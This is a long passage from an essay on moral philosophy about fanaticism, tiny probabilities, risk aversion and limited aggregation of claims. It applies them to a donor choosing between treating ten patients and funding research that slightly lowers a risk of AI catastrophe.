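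Most people find this absurd, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent. She dies that night, after 50,000 swaps have reduced her chance of getting any more years to less than one in 10²¹.

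Any theory about the value of uncertain prospects must respond to such a series in at least one of three ways:

- It can be *reckless*, so that for any sure payoff and any probability, however tiny, some larger payoff at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- It can be *timid*, so that sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight decrease in its probability.
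- It can be *non-transitive*, so that the last ticket needn't be better than the first even though every swap was an improvement.

If a theory isn't timid, a series of swaps like the devil's can lead from any sure thing to any tiny probability, with each swap an improvement. By transitivity, the last ticket is then better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas find none of these options comfortable. A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above any certain finite payoff. Timid theories usually put an upper limit on value, but then the value of helping people here can depend on what happens in places nobody can affect. If distant galaxies already contain enough happy people to bring the universe close to the limit, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value. Timid theories without such a limit run into versions of the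 same problem. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that if the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in people's lives, bounding utility can lead one to choose a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks rejecting it has worse implications. He has little trust in the intuition against it, since people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. He also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to let her choice depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. She may even know that she would prefer the risky option whatever she learned about such remote matters, yet not prefer it before learning about them.

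Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by Wilkinson's last argument or by Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, holds that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most thoroughgoing forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

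### Why the research is not a Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to reward you with an astronomical number of happy days. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you maximise expected value and there is no limit to how good the reward could be, you will hand over your wallet as long as he promises enough happy days.

Arthur's advisers can't raise the stakes to offset his doubts, because the country's population is fixed at 100 million. If they have overstated the donation's effect tenfold, he should treat the patients, whereas a mugger whose victim became ten times more doubtful could promise ten times as much. Arthur's probability is also fairly ordinary. One in two million is about the chance of tossing 21 heads in a row, while Wilkinson's one in 10¹⁰⁰ is about the chance of tossing 332.

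A series of deals like the devil's leads from the treatment to the research, but these deals are much less tempting. The series starts with ten people saved for certain. Each of the 21 deals halves the probability and multiplies the number of people saved by a little over two, ending with roughly a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million. Someone could turn down one of these deals without being timid, since she might happily accept half the probability for a hundred times as many people. Someone who accepts all 21 needn't be reckless, because she might refuse similar deals at even smaller probabilities. So Arthur's decision about funding the research doesn't commit him to accepting or rejecting fanaticism.

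*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the whole risk as too remote to think about, but it doesn't fully answer a donor, whose own chance of preventing a disaster can be tiny even if the risk is 5 per cent.

Because the population is finite, the research also has a definite expected value. It might not have one if we counted the whole future. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, describes a game whose possible gains and losses, multiplied by their probabilities, are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on forever. Adding these numbers in different orders can give any total, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that the future may also lack an expected value, and that expected value theory would then need to be extended before it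 could rank any real options.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. Whether the rule affects Arthur depends on the threshold.

If the threshold is above one in a million, Arthur can ignore the catastrophe completely, and he should treat the patients. If it is below five in ten million, the rule makes no difference, and the research still saves 50 expected lives. A threshold in between, say seven in ten million, gives an odd result. The catastrophe then counts as 100 expected deaths if Arthur does nothing, but it doesn't count if he funds the research. A rule meant to stop people from chasing small probabilities therefore makes the research appear to save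 100 expected lives instead of 50.

There is no obvious place to put the threshold. If it is high enough to exclude Arthur's donation, a motorcyclist may also ignore the half-a-micromort risk of riding just over four miles. If he makes that ride every day for forty years, his total risk of death is about 0.7 per cent. More generally, if someone ignores a million independent risks of one in a million each, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the disasters happens. She could avoid this by considering the risks together, but then whether she may ignore a given risk depends on how she groups it with others.

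The rule also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If "an AI catastrophe" is a single outcome, its probability is one in a million. If a catastrophe on each of the about 30,000 days in a citizen's lifetime is a separate outcome, the average probability is one in 30 billion. The treatment's outcomes can be divided too, since the patients' lives could differ in countless small ways. Beckstead and Thomas note that if one divides finely enough, every outcome falls below the threshold, so the rule leaves nothing to compare.

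Smith's preferred version avoids some of these problems. According to Wilkinson, Smith sets the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes below the probability of the least likely outcome. But this version is compatible with fanaticism, and it gives Arthur no reason to ignore the catastrophe.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better rule, which they call tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. A tail discounter ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at both ends, up to some small probability, except to break ties. How finely one divides the outcomes no longer matters. Suppose Arthur ignores the worst 1 in 100,000. The catastrophe falls entirely within this tail, so he treats the patients. But if the risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent, nearly all of it would lie outside the tail, and reducing it by five in ten million would count in full. A tail discounter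 who refuses to fund the research in Curran's case could therefore still fund research that reduces a more realistic risk by the same amount. However, tail discounting violates the independence condition, and Kosonen argues that a trader could exploit this by offering a tail discounter a series of trades that leaves her worse off.

Someone who wants to ignore small effects whatever the starting risk would need a threshold for *differences* in probability. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that resisting fanaticism this thoroughly leads to preferences that go in a circle, given two other very plausible principles. For example, a wheel might have a million equally likely slots, each marked with the number of people saved if it comes up. Every slot starts at ten million. A trade adds one to every slot, then takes a million off one of them. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million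 differences will accept, because the trade almost certainly saves one more person. After a million such trades, one for each slot, every slot has gained a million and lost a million, so she is back where she started even though she preferred each arrangement to the one before.

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that longtermism survives even if we ignore tiny probabilities. She considers three ways it might fail: the risk of existential catastrophe might be too low to count, the future might look too small once we ignore unlikely scenarios such as space settlement, or each person's chance of making a difference might be negligible. Most published estimates of AI risk are far too high for the first problem to apply. The third is the most serious for Arthur, and it depends partly on whether he should consider his donation alone or together with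 those of many other donors.

In a 2026 book, Tarsney reaches a fairly similar practical conclusion with a different argument. We are always very uncertain about how good or bad the world is in ways our choices don't affect. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty means even quite cautious views must very often agree with expected value, although they leave some freedom when the probabilities are extreme enough.

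### Risk aversion

A person can take every probability seriously and still dislike risk. She might prefer saving ten people for certain to an even chance of saving twenty-five. Whether risk aversion favours treating the patients depends on what she is risk-averse about.

Suppose first that Arthur cares about the number of people *he* saves, and each additional person adds a little less utility. If the utility of saving *n* people is *n* to the power 0.9, the two options are almost tied, and at any lower power he should treat the patients. So slight risk aversion of this kind is enough to eliminate the research's five-to-one advantage.

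Now suppose he cares about how many people die, whether or not he could have saved them, and thinks each additional death is slightly worse than the one before. If the badness of *n* deaths is *n* to the power 1.1, the research is about 25 times as good as the treatment. This is a form of catastrophe aversion. Stefánsson discusses Ralph Keeney's definition, on which, if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with a smaller chance of a larger disaster is more catastrophic. On this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, and someone averse to catastrophe will pay more to prevent it.

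The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that separates attitudes to risk from the utility of outcomes. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The value of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse one plus the possible gain in utility multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the better outcome and the function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², for example, an even chance of a gain adds only a quarter of that gain.

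If Arthur applies this function to the number of people he saves, his one-in-two-million chance shrinks to one in four trillion, and the research is practically worthless. But if he applies it to what happens to the country, the catastrophe is the worse outcome, and its weight roughly doubles, from one in a million to two in a million. The research counts as saving about 100 lives, and its advantage over the treatment rises to ten to one. The second calculation seems more appropriate if Arthur cares about the people at risk rather than about how many of them he saves himself.

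Risk aversion can still count against preventing a catastrophe if survival could lead to something worse. Richard Pettigrew has argued that, for this reason, risk-averse consequentialists should be inclined to prefer human extinction to a long future. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and survival has a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a miserable one worth −50. The expected value of survival is 4. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², its risk-weighted value is −50 + 0.81 × 60, or −1.4, which is lower than the value of extinction. Arthur doesn't face this problem as long as the worst possible outcome is the death of everyone in his country.

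### If one person had everything at stake

All these objections are about how a decision-maker should treat probability, and they would apply even if only one person were affected. Suppose a patient can choose between ten more years of life for certain and a one-in-two-million chance of 100 million years. She might wonder whether her doctor could know such a small probability, whether she may ignore it, and how much risk she is willing to take. Nobody else has a claim, so anti-aggregative views give no reason against taking the gamble.

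The two kinds of objection can also lead to different conclusions when many people are affected. If each citizen faced an independent one-in-a-million risk, Arthur's donation would be almost certain to save dozens of people, so neither a threshold for his chance of success nor ordinary risk aversion would give him much reason not to donate. But each citizen's own risk would still fall by only half a micromort, so someone who compares claims one person at a time, by each person's prospects, would still tell Arthur to treat the patients.

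## Why some moral theories refuse to add up claims

The case for comparing claims one person at a time doesn't depend on risk. Philosophers usually make it with examples in which the outcomes are known and the only question is whom to help.

A famous example comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on a man's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting very painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour to run, and his injuries won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

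Late Train has the same structure, but a life is at stake. A bystander must delay a trainload of passengers to save a man on the track. Curran adds the condition that each passenger is only somewhat late. If the train is big enough, some passengers will need urgent medical care and may die because of the delay, so without this condition the case would weigh the man's life against other lives.

### Worse outcomes and wrong acts

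The verdict on Late Train can be a claim about outcomes, that no amount of lateness is as bad as a death, or only a claim about action, that the bystander may not act on the total lateness even if it is worse than the death. Heikkinen (2022) points out in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* that most anti-aggregative views come in both versions.

Larry Temkin is drawn to the claim about outcomes. He thinks it would be worse for fifty people to have quadriplegia than for virtually any number of people to have a slight cold. But this view can produce cycles, like the one with death, quadriplegia and broken wrists. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, considers such cycles a serious problem for a theory of what is better, but a much less serious one for a theory of what to choose, because even utilitarians can face cycles of choice. Suppose a utilitarian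 is awarding a prize and there are three possible candidates. Everybody else would be happiest if Hugh won, then Iris, then Jack, but Jack would be devastated to lose to Hugh in particular. When only two of them are in the running, she should choose Hugh over Iris, Iris over Jack, and Jack over Hugh.

Curran's argument relies only on the claim about action. Someone who rejects that claim doesn't have to endorse every act that produces the best total. She might think that enough headaches outweigh a life when deciding whom to help, and still deny that anyone may kill a person to cure those headaches.

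### Nobody suffers the total

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism takes a way of choosing that makes sense for one person and applies it to a whole society. Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more later, and she is the one who benefits. When one person suffers so that others can gain, no larger being has both the suffering and the gain. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. In Late Train, likewise, nobody experiences the passengers' combined inconvenience, so nobody has a complaint as large as the total.

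An aggregationist can agree that nobody experiences the total. She can say that each delay is bad for a different passenger and that there are a great many delays, which doesn't require any one person to suffer them all. The argument may also prove too much. Nobody dies five deaths, so it would seem to give us no reason to save five people rather than one.

John Taurek accepted that conclusion in a 1977 paper, *Should the Numbers Count?* Moreno (2022) describes Taurek's main example in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* Six people will die without a drug. Five of them need a fifth of the supply each, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Taurek responds to the suggestion that it would be better to save the five by asking for whom it would be better. It would be better for each of the five and worse for David, but there is no further person for whom it would be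 better. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance.

In the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Frances Kamm argues against Taurek's view without adding anything up. It is worse if Beth and Carl both die than if only Beth dies, because it is worse for Carl and better for nobody. Beth's death alone is just as bad as David's death alone. We can therefore replace Beth's death alone with David's in the first comparison, which shows that it is worse if Beth and Carl die than if only David dies. Taurek would have to deny that the two single deaths are equally bad, perhaps by saying that nobody can compare them except from some person's point of view. That is consistent, but it gives up the idea that one stranger's death is as bad as another's, so most people who object to aggregation don't follow him.

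### Respect and justification

Kamm's reason for limiting aggregation is respect. If the bystander weighs the passengers' schedules against the man's life, she fails to take seriously how much he has to lose. It isn't entirely clear whether respect forbids her even to think about the delays or only to treat them as a reason for letting him die, and Tomlin notes that Kamm herself moves between these readings. The bystander owes the passengers respect too, and an aggregationist will say that she shows it by giving each delay the weight it deserves. So the appeal to respect describes what seems wrong in Late Train, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already see the case that way.

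Scanlon's reason comes from contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A person's reasons for rejecting a principle must be their own, a requirement Derek Parfit called the individualist restriction. A football fan can object that he would miss fifteen minutes of the match, but nobody can object on behalf of a hundred million fans. The man in the transmitter room has a far stronger objection to a principle that leaves him there for an hour.

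This explains more clearly why sums don't matter. Justifying an act means justifying it to someone, and no one has the combined claim. But a critic can ask why people shouldn't be allowed to object together, and the restriction to individual objections has some harsh results. Suppose a doctor can spare either one patient thirty years of pain or a million patients twenty-nine years each. The single patient has the strongest individual objection, so the restriction favours her. Parfit argued in 2003 that Scanlon should drop the restriction. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, instead tries to show that a theory can justify acts to individuals and still let numbers make a difference, without counting them directly.

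### Comparing claims in pairs

A non-aggregative decision-maker who can save either one person from death or ten from paralysis compares the one person's claim with each of the other ten separately. The one person's claim is stronger each time, so she saves that person. She would do the same if the alternative were to spare a million people headaches, or a billion people paralysis. Tomlin finds the last verdict so implausible that he ranks pure non-aggregation below every alternative he considers.

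When we can save either two people or one other person from death, comparing their claims one against one always gives a tie. Scanlon argues that we should then save the larger group. Suppose Ann and David need rescuing, their claims are equal, and we can save only one of them. Then suppose Carl also needs rescuing, and we can save him together with Ann. If we may still save either side, Carl can complain that his life made no difference to the decision, while David's life was enough to balance Ann's. To give Carl's claim the same force as everyone else's, we must let it break the tie. Kamm has a similar argument, in which Ann's and David's claims balance each other and Carl's is left unbalanced.

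Michael Otsuka has objected that this argument covertly aggregates claims. Carl's claim only ties with David's when the two are compared alone, and it becomes decisive only in combination with Ann's. It is hard to see how a strict pairwise theorist could answer him without admitting that claims can at least count in combination. Kamm also has to limit the argument. Suppose Carl has only a sore throat, which we can cure if we save Ann. Kamm thinks it would be wrong to let that cure decide whether Ann or David lives, and she calls such benefits irrelevant utilities.

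Scanlon and Kamm both think numbers can matter. If Arthur had to choose between saving his ten patients and saving fifty other people who would certainly die, both would tell him to save the fifty.

### Claims that are strong enough to count

Scanlon also allows numbers to matter between unequal harms if the lesser harm is serious enough to be relevant to the greater one. He gives no precise test, and as Tomlin notes, it is a challenge to fit this into a theory that hears objections one at a time. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a rule, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims:

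- A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it.
- Her claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
- The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims on each side, weighted by their strength, and satisfies the larger total.

Suppose a claim against paralysis is a third as strong as a claim against death, and a claim against a headache is a millionth as strong. Ten claims against paralysis are relevant and add up to more than three claims against death, so they outweigh one person's claim against death. Ten million claims against headaches would add up to ten claims against death if they counted, but they aren't relevant, so their total is zero and the one person is saved.

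In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) bases the line between relevant and irrelevant claims on how much concern a person is allowed to have for her own life. Suppose a woman is about to become paraplegic and a stranger has a fatal illness. She can afford to cure only one of them, and nobody else can help. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but saving herself would not be wrong. An outsider who imagines being in her position can therefore sympathise with her wish to put her own claim first, so it counts. If she only had a headache coming on, it would be wrong to cure that and let the stranger die, so her claim would not count. Relevance therefore depends on how large a sacrifice morality would require of her.

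This gives the line a basis independent of the cases it is meant to explain. However, it uses a permission people have in dealing with their own interests to guide a rescuer who has no personal stake. John Halstead objects that the modification is ad hoc, made to rescue the common-sense verdicts. Voorhoeve replies that those verdicts are part of the evidence, and that the rule also combines two ways of treating people as equals, counting everyone's claims in one sum and considering each person's claim separately. Like Thomas Nagel, he thinks morality should reflect both.

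The common-sense verdicts seem to be widely shared, at least among people who like philosophy. Voorhoeve reports an online survey by Korbinian Rüger of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list.

| Could enough cases of paraplegia outweigh one death? | Could enough headaches? | Views that agree | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
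| Yes | Yes | Utilitarianism and other fully aggregative views | 4.1% |
| Yes | No | Voorhoeve's rule | 63.9% |
| No | No | Non-aggregative views | 31.2% |
| No | Yes | None of these | 0.8% |

Voorhoeve warns that people with an interest in aggregation were probably overrepresented. He also gives an example from public policy. In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments for Medicaid, which provides health care for the poor, by cost-effectiveness. They put capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis, and there was a public outcry.

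Daniel Hausman points out that public health systems treat many minor ailments and hardly anyone objects. Voorhoeve replies that a few colds turn into deadly infections, and that citizens may be willing to pay more tax for a system that covers minor ailments, in which case treating them takes nothing away from the dying. Oregon's Medicaid patients didn't provide most of the program's funding, so the claims of the mildly ill and the dying did compete there.

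### From headaches to deaths in small steps

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argues that if "worse than" is transitive, anyone who accepts some fairly ordinary comparisons must accept that enough mild headaches are worse than one death. One death is less bad than some large number of slightly lesser harms, such as severe disabilities, and those are less bad than a still larger number of harms that are slightly less serious still. Enough steps of this kind lead to mild headaches.

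An anti-aggregationist whose view is only about action can accept this and still refuse to let anyone die for the sake of curing headaches. But a version of the argument also applies to choices. In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Mann (2022) gives an example with three options: save one person from death, a hundred from serious injury, or a million from headaches. Mann assumes that headaches are relevant to injuries and injuries to death, but headaches are not relevant to death, and that a hundred injuries outweigh a death and a thousand headaches outweigh an injury. Compared in pairs, the injuries beat the death, the headaches beat the injuries, and the death beats the headaches. So when all three options are available, whichever one the rescuer chooses, another beats it.

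Voorhoeve would compare every claim with the strongest competing claim on any option. The headaches then don't count, and the rescuer should prevent the injuries. But if she couldn't save the dying person, she should cure the headaches instead. Critics, including Norcross, Parfit and Halstead, find it odd that she should have to find out whether she can save someone she won't save either way.

Voorhoeve replies with an everyday parallel. You have a spare room and may keep it empty for privacy, although it would be good of you to take in an asylum seeker. Then an old friend, whom you once promised to put up, asks to stay. You may not break the promise just to be left alone, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. The friend's request therefore affects what you may do even if you turn him down. Similarly, Voorhoeve thinks it would be disrespectful to a dying person to cure headaches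 instead of saving him, but it would not be disrespectful to prevent serious injuries instead. The parallel shows that an option can matter even if nobody takes it, but it doesn't answer the critics' doubt that a claim against death has the same power as a promise.

Mann agrees with Voorhoeve about this example but thinks his method gives the wrong answers in others. She distinguishes reasons that are outweighed from reasons that have no weight in a given comparison. A headache counts in favour of the third option when the alternative is to prevent injuries, but not when the alternative is to save a life. So she compares options two at a time and proposes a separate rule for choosing among those that form a cycle.

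Other critics, including John Broome and Michael Huemer, argue that the intuition itself may be unreliable, because nobody can imagine a billion headaches and so we may underestimate how bad they are. This is a problem for someone who claims that the headaches are less bad than a death. It is less of a problem for Scanlon, who can concede that we underestimate the total, since the total wasn't his reason for rescuing the man.

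### Groups with different claims

In all these cases, everyone on the same side has the same kind of claim. Tomlin argues that the relevance rule breaks down when people on the same side have different kinds of claims. He assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh a death, ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one, and mild impairments are not relevant to death. He tests two readings of the rule. To count, a claim might have to be strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the opposing side, or with the strongest claim on either side.

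| Test for relevance | Group A | Group B | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest opposing claim | 1 death | 10 severe | B |
| Strongest opposing claim | 1 death, 1 mild | 10 severe, 1 billion mild | A, if B was only just ahead |
| Strongest claim on either side | 100 mild | 10 severe | A |
| Strongest claim on either side | 100 mild, 1 death | 10 severe | B |

In the second row, the one mild impairment in group A counts because the strongest competing claim is a severe impairment, while the billion in group B don't count because they compete with a death. In the last row, a lifeboat is heading to group A when the crew learn that someone there is also dying. The death makes the hundred mild impairments irrelevant, so the crew must turn round and save group B. Tomlin had accepted the relevance view until he devised these cases. He tries two more complicated tests, which also fail, and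 doubts that any test can both treat equal claims equally and ensure that adding a person in need never makes a group less worth saving.

Victor Tadros proposed judging which claims are relevant step by step, rather than once and for all. The rescuer starts with the strongest claim and asks whether the other side has enough relevant claims to match it. If so, she sets the matched claims aside and goes on to the next strongest. In the lifeboat case, the ten severe impairments match the death, so she saves group A because of the hundred mild ones left over. In the second row, a billion mild impairments are set against only one, so she saves group B. Van Gils and Tomlin have developed a version called Sequential Claims-Matching. Van Gils's thesis discusses two remaining ambiguities: how to match the claims and what to do when only part of a claim is left over.

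Tomlin sees a problem here too. Once the serious claims on each side balance, a single headache could decide who lives, though Kamm held that a sore throat should not.

Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, defends the rule without this repair and keeps the test against the strongest opposing claim. That test treats equal claims differently, but those claims also face different opposing claims. Someone who thinks a claim matters only in comparison with what the rescuer would give up may find this acceptable, though it is harder to accept that the claims of a billion people could lose to one person's claim.

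Tomlin also asks how the rule would apply to a budget that can be divided. Suppose a hospital can save a dying patient cheaply, treat a few severe impairments at great expense, or treat many mild ones cheaply. A rule that ignores every claim irrelevant to the dying patient's would have the hospital save her and then spend the rest on the severe impairments. But once she is safe, ignoring the mild cases does not help her. Arthur avoids this problem because he can afford only one project, but most donors can split their money.

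### Horton's case for always aggregating

Joe Horton argues in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that no partially aggregative view can give acceptable answers about mixed groups. This argument doesn't depend on risk, though he has separate arguments that do. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) restates it with four harms of increasing seriousness: losing a finger (1), losing a limb (2), paraplegia (4) and death (8). Losing a finger is relevant when weighed against losing a limb or paraplegia, but not against death. A partially aggregative view then gives these verdicts.

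| Choice | Whom to save | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 limbs | The limbs | 10 is more than 8 |
| 100 paraplegias or 1,000 fingers | The fingers | 1,000 is more than 400 |
| 1 death or 1,000 fingers | The one facing death | Fingers are irrelevant to death |
| 100 paraplegias or 5 limbs | Those facing paraplegia | 400 is more than 10 |

Suppose a hospital puts the dying patient and the hundred facing paraplegia in one ward, and everyone facing the loss of a limb or finger in another. It can treat only one ward.

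If the hospital saves the limbs and fingers, its choice is hard to reconcile with the third row, where the dying patient beat the thousand fingers. A hundred people facing paraplegia have now joined his side and only five people facing the loss of a limb have joined the other, yet his side loses. Hart considers this result devastating, and at least one of the matching rules that van Gils and Tomlin discuss leads to it. If the hospital saves the first ward instead, the two groups that lost separately in the first two rows win together.

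Hart would accept the second result. Whichever ward the hospital chooses, its choice goes against two of the four verdicts, so every partially aggregative view must sometimes let a combination reverse the results of separate contests. He compares this to a football team that is worse than its opponents in every position but still wins because its players work well together.

Footballers affect one another's play, however, while patients in a ward don't change how much anyone else has to lose. The comparison helps only if one claim can affect how much another counts, which defenders of relevance believe and Horton denies. Full aggregation avoids the reversal because it adds the numbers, giving totals of 408 for the first ward and 1,010 for the second. But it would also mean letting the dying patient die to save a thousand fingers.

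## Judging each person's prospects in advance

In the hospital cases, everyone knows what each patient stands to lose. But almost certainly none of Arthur's citizens will die in the catastrophe, whatever he does. To compare their claims with the patients', he needs to know how strong a claim each citizen has to a small reduction in risk.

On the ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim on an option is the difference between how well she can expect to fare with it and without it. When only one harm is at issue, this comes to

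strength of claim = *h* × (*p* − *q*),

where *h* is how bad the harm would be for her, *p* is her probability of suffering it without the option, and *q* is her probability of suffering it with the option.

If we set the badness of death at 1, each patient's claim is close to 1, because she will die without the treatment and will almost certainly live with it. Each citizen's risk of death falls from 0.000001 to 0.0000005, so each citizen's claim is 0.0000005. A patient's claim is therefore about two million times as strong as a citizen's.

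A non-aggregative decision-maker compares each patient with each citizen. The patient has the stronger claim in all one billion comparisons, so the ten patients should get the treatment.

This verdict would hold even if the treatment gave each patient only a 1 per cent chance of survival. The treatment would then save a tenth of a life in expectation, against 50 for the research, but each patient's claim would still be 20,000 times as strong as any citizen's. A larger population wouldn't change the verdict either, because claims are compared one person at a time, and each patient's claim would still be stronger than that of any added citizen.

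### Are tiny risks relevant to near-certain death?

The citizens' claims are more likely to prevail on a partially aggregative view. They add up to 50 deaths, compared with ten for the patients, so this view favors the research if the citizens' claims are relevant.

Curran argues that they aren't. She turns Voorhoeve's account of relevance into what she calls the Sacrifice Test. A claim against a smaller harm is relevant to a claim against a greater one only if someone would be permitted to refuse to suffer the smaller harm to save another person from the greater one.

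Curran applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue. Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Nobody else is around, and she will probably suffocate if he does nothing. The road is fairly dangerous and visibility is poor, so crossing carries a very small risk that a vehicle will kill him. Curran expects most people to agree that Harry would be wrong not to help. If so, claims against tiny risks of death fail the test, and the citizens' claims are no more relevant to the patients' claims than headaches would be.

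It is hard to disagree about Harry given Arthur's numbers. Half a micromort is about the average risk of walking 19 miles in Britain, which is too small to justify letting a child choke. Curran mentions that some people may react differently to an abstract version in which the rescuer must enter a low-risk death lottery. She isn't sure she shares that reaction, and she gives more weight to how people approach risk in everyday situations.

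Harry's duty is a less clear guide to cases involving 100 million people. Suppose ten children are choking, and they will live only if 100 million people each cross a separate road at a risk of half a micromort. Each person runs no more risk than Harry did, but it is no longer obvious that they must all cross, because about 50 of them will die to save ten children. By contrast, if 100 million people each accept a headache to save ten children, none of them suffers a harm anything like death.

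Curran accepts that if we look at outcomes, we expect some people to die, and those people bear the sum of many small risks. But someone who judges ex ante looks only at prospects, and nobody's prospects worsen by the total. Adding up small changes in prospects would therefore be like adding up the passengers' delays in Late Train. She also thinks it would be disrespectful to weigh such tiny risks against a patient's near-certain death.

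This is consistent, but it assumes that only prospects matter. Someone who cares about the 50 deaths can agree that Harry must cross the road and still want to add up the risks. Changing the example to a shared risk doesn't help settle the matter, because if all 100 million people had to cross one bridge with a one-in-two-million chance of collapsing, we would be back to Arthur's choice.

The test also sets no minimum size for a risk to count. Harry may surely stay where he is if crossing would give him a 50% chance of death. Suppose, then, that any risk is relevant to one twice as large. We can take the same 21 steps as in the series of deals that led from the treatment to the research. They start with ten people facing certain death, then 22 each facing a 50% chance of it, and end with 100 million each facing a risk of about one in two million.

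At each step, the larger group wins, because its claims are relevant and add up to slightly more. Yet the last group loses to the first. This is the same kind of cycle as the one with death, quadriplegia and broken wrists, but here everyone faces the same harm, so the partial aggregationist can't explain the cycle by saying that a broken wrist is too trivial to compare with a death.

### The case for looking at prospects

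Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), using cases about vaccination. A virus will kill a million young children unless a government vaccinates them. Frick compares three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but leaves each with a paralysed leg and a limp for life.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The risks are independent.
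- Vaccine 3 is certain to save 999,000 children unharmed and certain to fail the other 1,000, because of their genotype. Doctors know who they are.

Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about 1,000 deaths, but Frick thinks it is permissible for the government to choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1 and wrong to choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1. Suppose a lifelong limp is a twentieth as bad as death. Every child then has a claim of 0.049 (0.05 − 0.001) in favour of Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. If the choice is between Vaccines 1 and 3, each of the 1,000 doomed children has a claim of 0.95 in favour of Vaccine 1, far stronger than anyone else's claim.

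Frick supports the verdict on Vaccine 2 by considering one child at a time. If the vaccine is the right choice for a single child, it is hard to see why it would be wrong for a million. Real vaccination programmes also expose many people to a very small risk of serious harm. Each person may have good reason to accept the vaccine, even though the programme is almost certain to harm someone.

Critics object that the ex ante view gives moral weight to information that doesn't change what happens to anyone. Suppose Vaccine 2 fails because of a genotype that nobody has tested for. A cheap blood test would make it very similar to Vaccine 3 without changing which children die. A defender could reply that the government can only justify its choice on the evidence it has. That reply would sound rather unconvincing if the government had deliberately avoided the test.

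The choice of Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1 also follows from the ex ante Pareto principle, which favours an option that gives everyone better prospects. Curran calls the principle "extremely plausible" and counts it against ex post views that they violate it. However, the principle doesn't apply to Arthur's choice, because neither of his options gives everyone better prospects. It also doesn't favour non-aggregative views over fully aggregative ones, because the sum of people's prospects improves whenever everyone's prospects do.

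Frick doesn't accept every plan that improves everyone's prospects. If researchers could cure a common disease by performing a fatal experiment on one person chosen by lottery, everyone might welcome the plan before the draw, but afterwards nobody could justify the experiment to the person chosen. Frick therefore requires every action in a procedure to be justifiable to each person at the time it is taken. But this rules out some plans that are in everyone's interest beforehand, so his view no longer fully satisfies the Pareto principle.

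### When the ex ante and ex post views disagree

Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, illustrates the conflict between the two views with a case called Side Effects. A million people are at risk of a fatal disease. Exactly one of them will die without treatment, but nobody can tell who. A pill would remove the risk but cause nausea, and each person would be worse off with the nausea than with the risk. (Curran's draft gives the risk as 0.001 per cent, but one in a million is 0.0001 per cent.)

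The nausea needn't be very bad to outweigh the benefit. For someone with forty years left to live, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens life expectancy by about 21 minutes, so a pill that removed that risk but left her nauseous all afternoon would not be worth taking.

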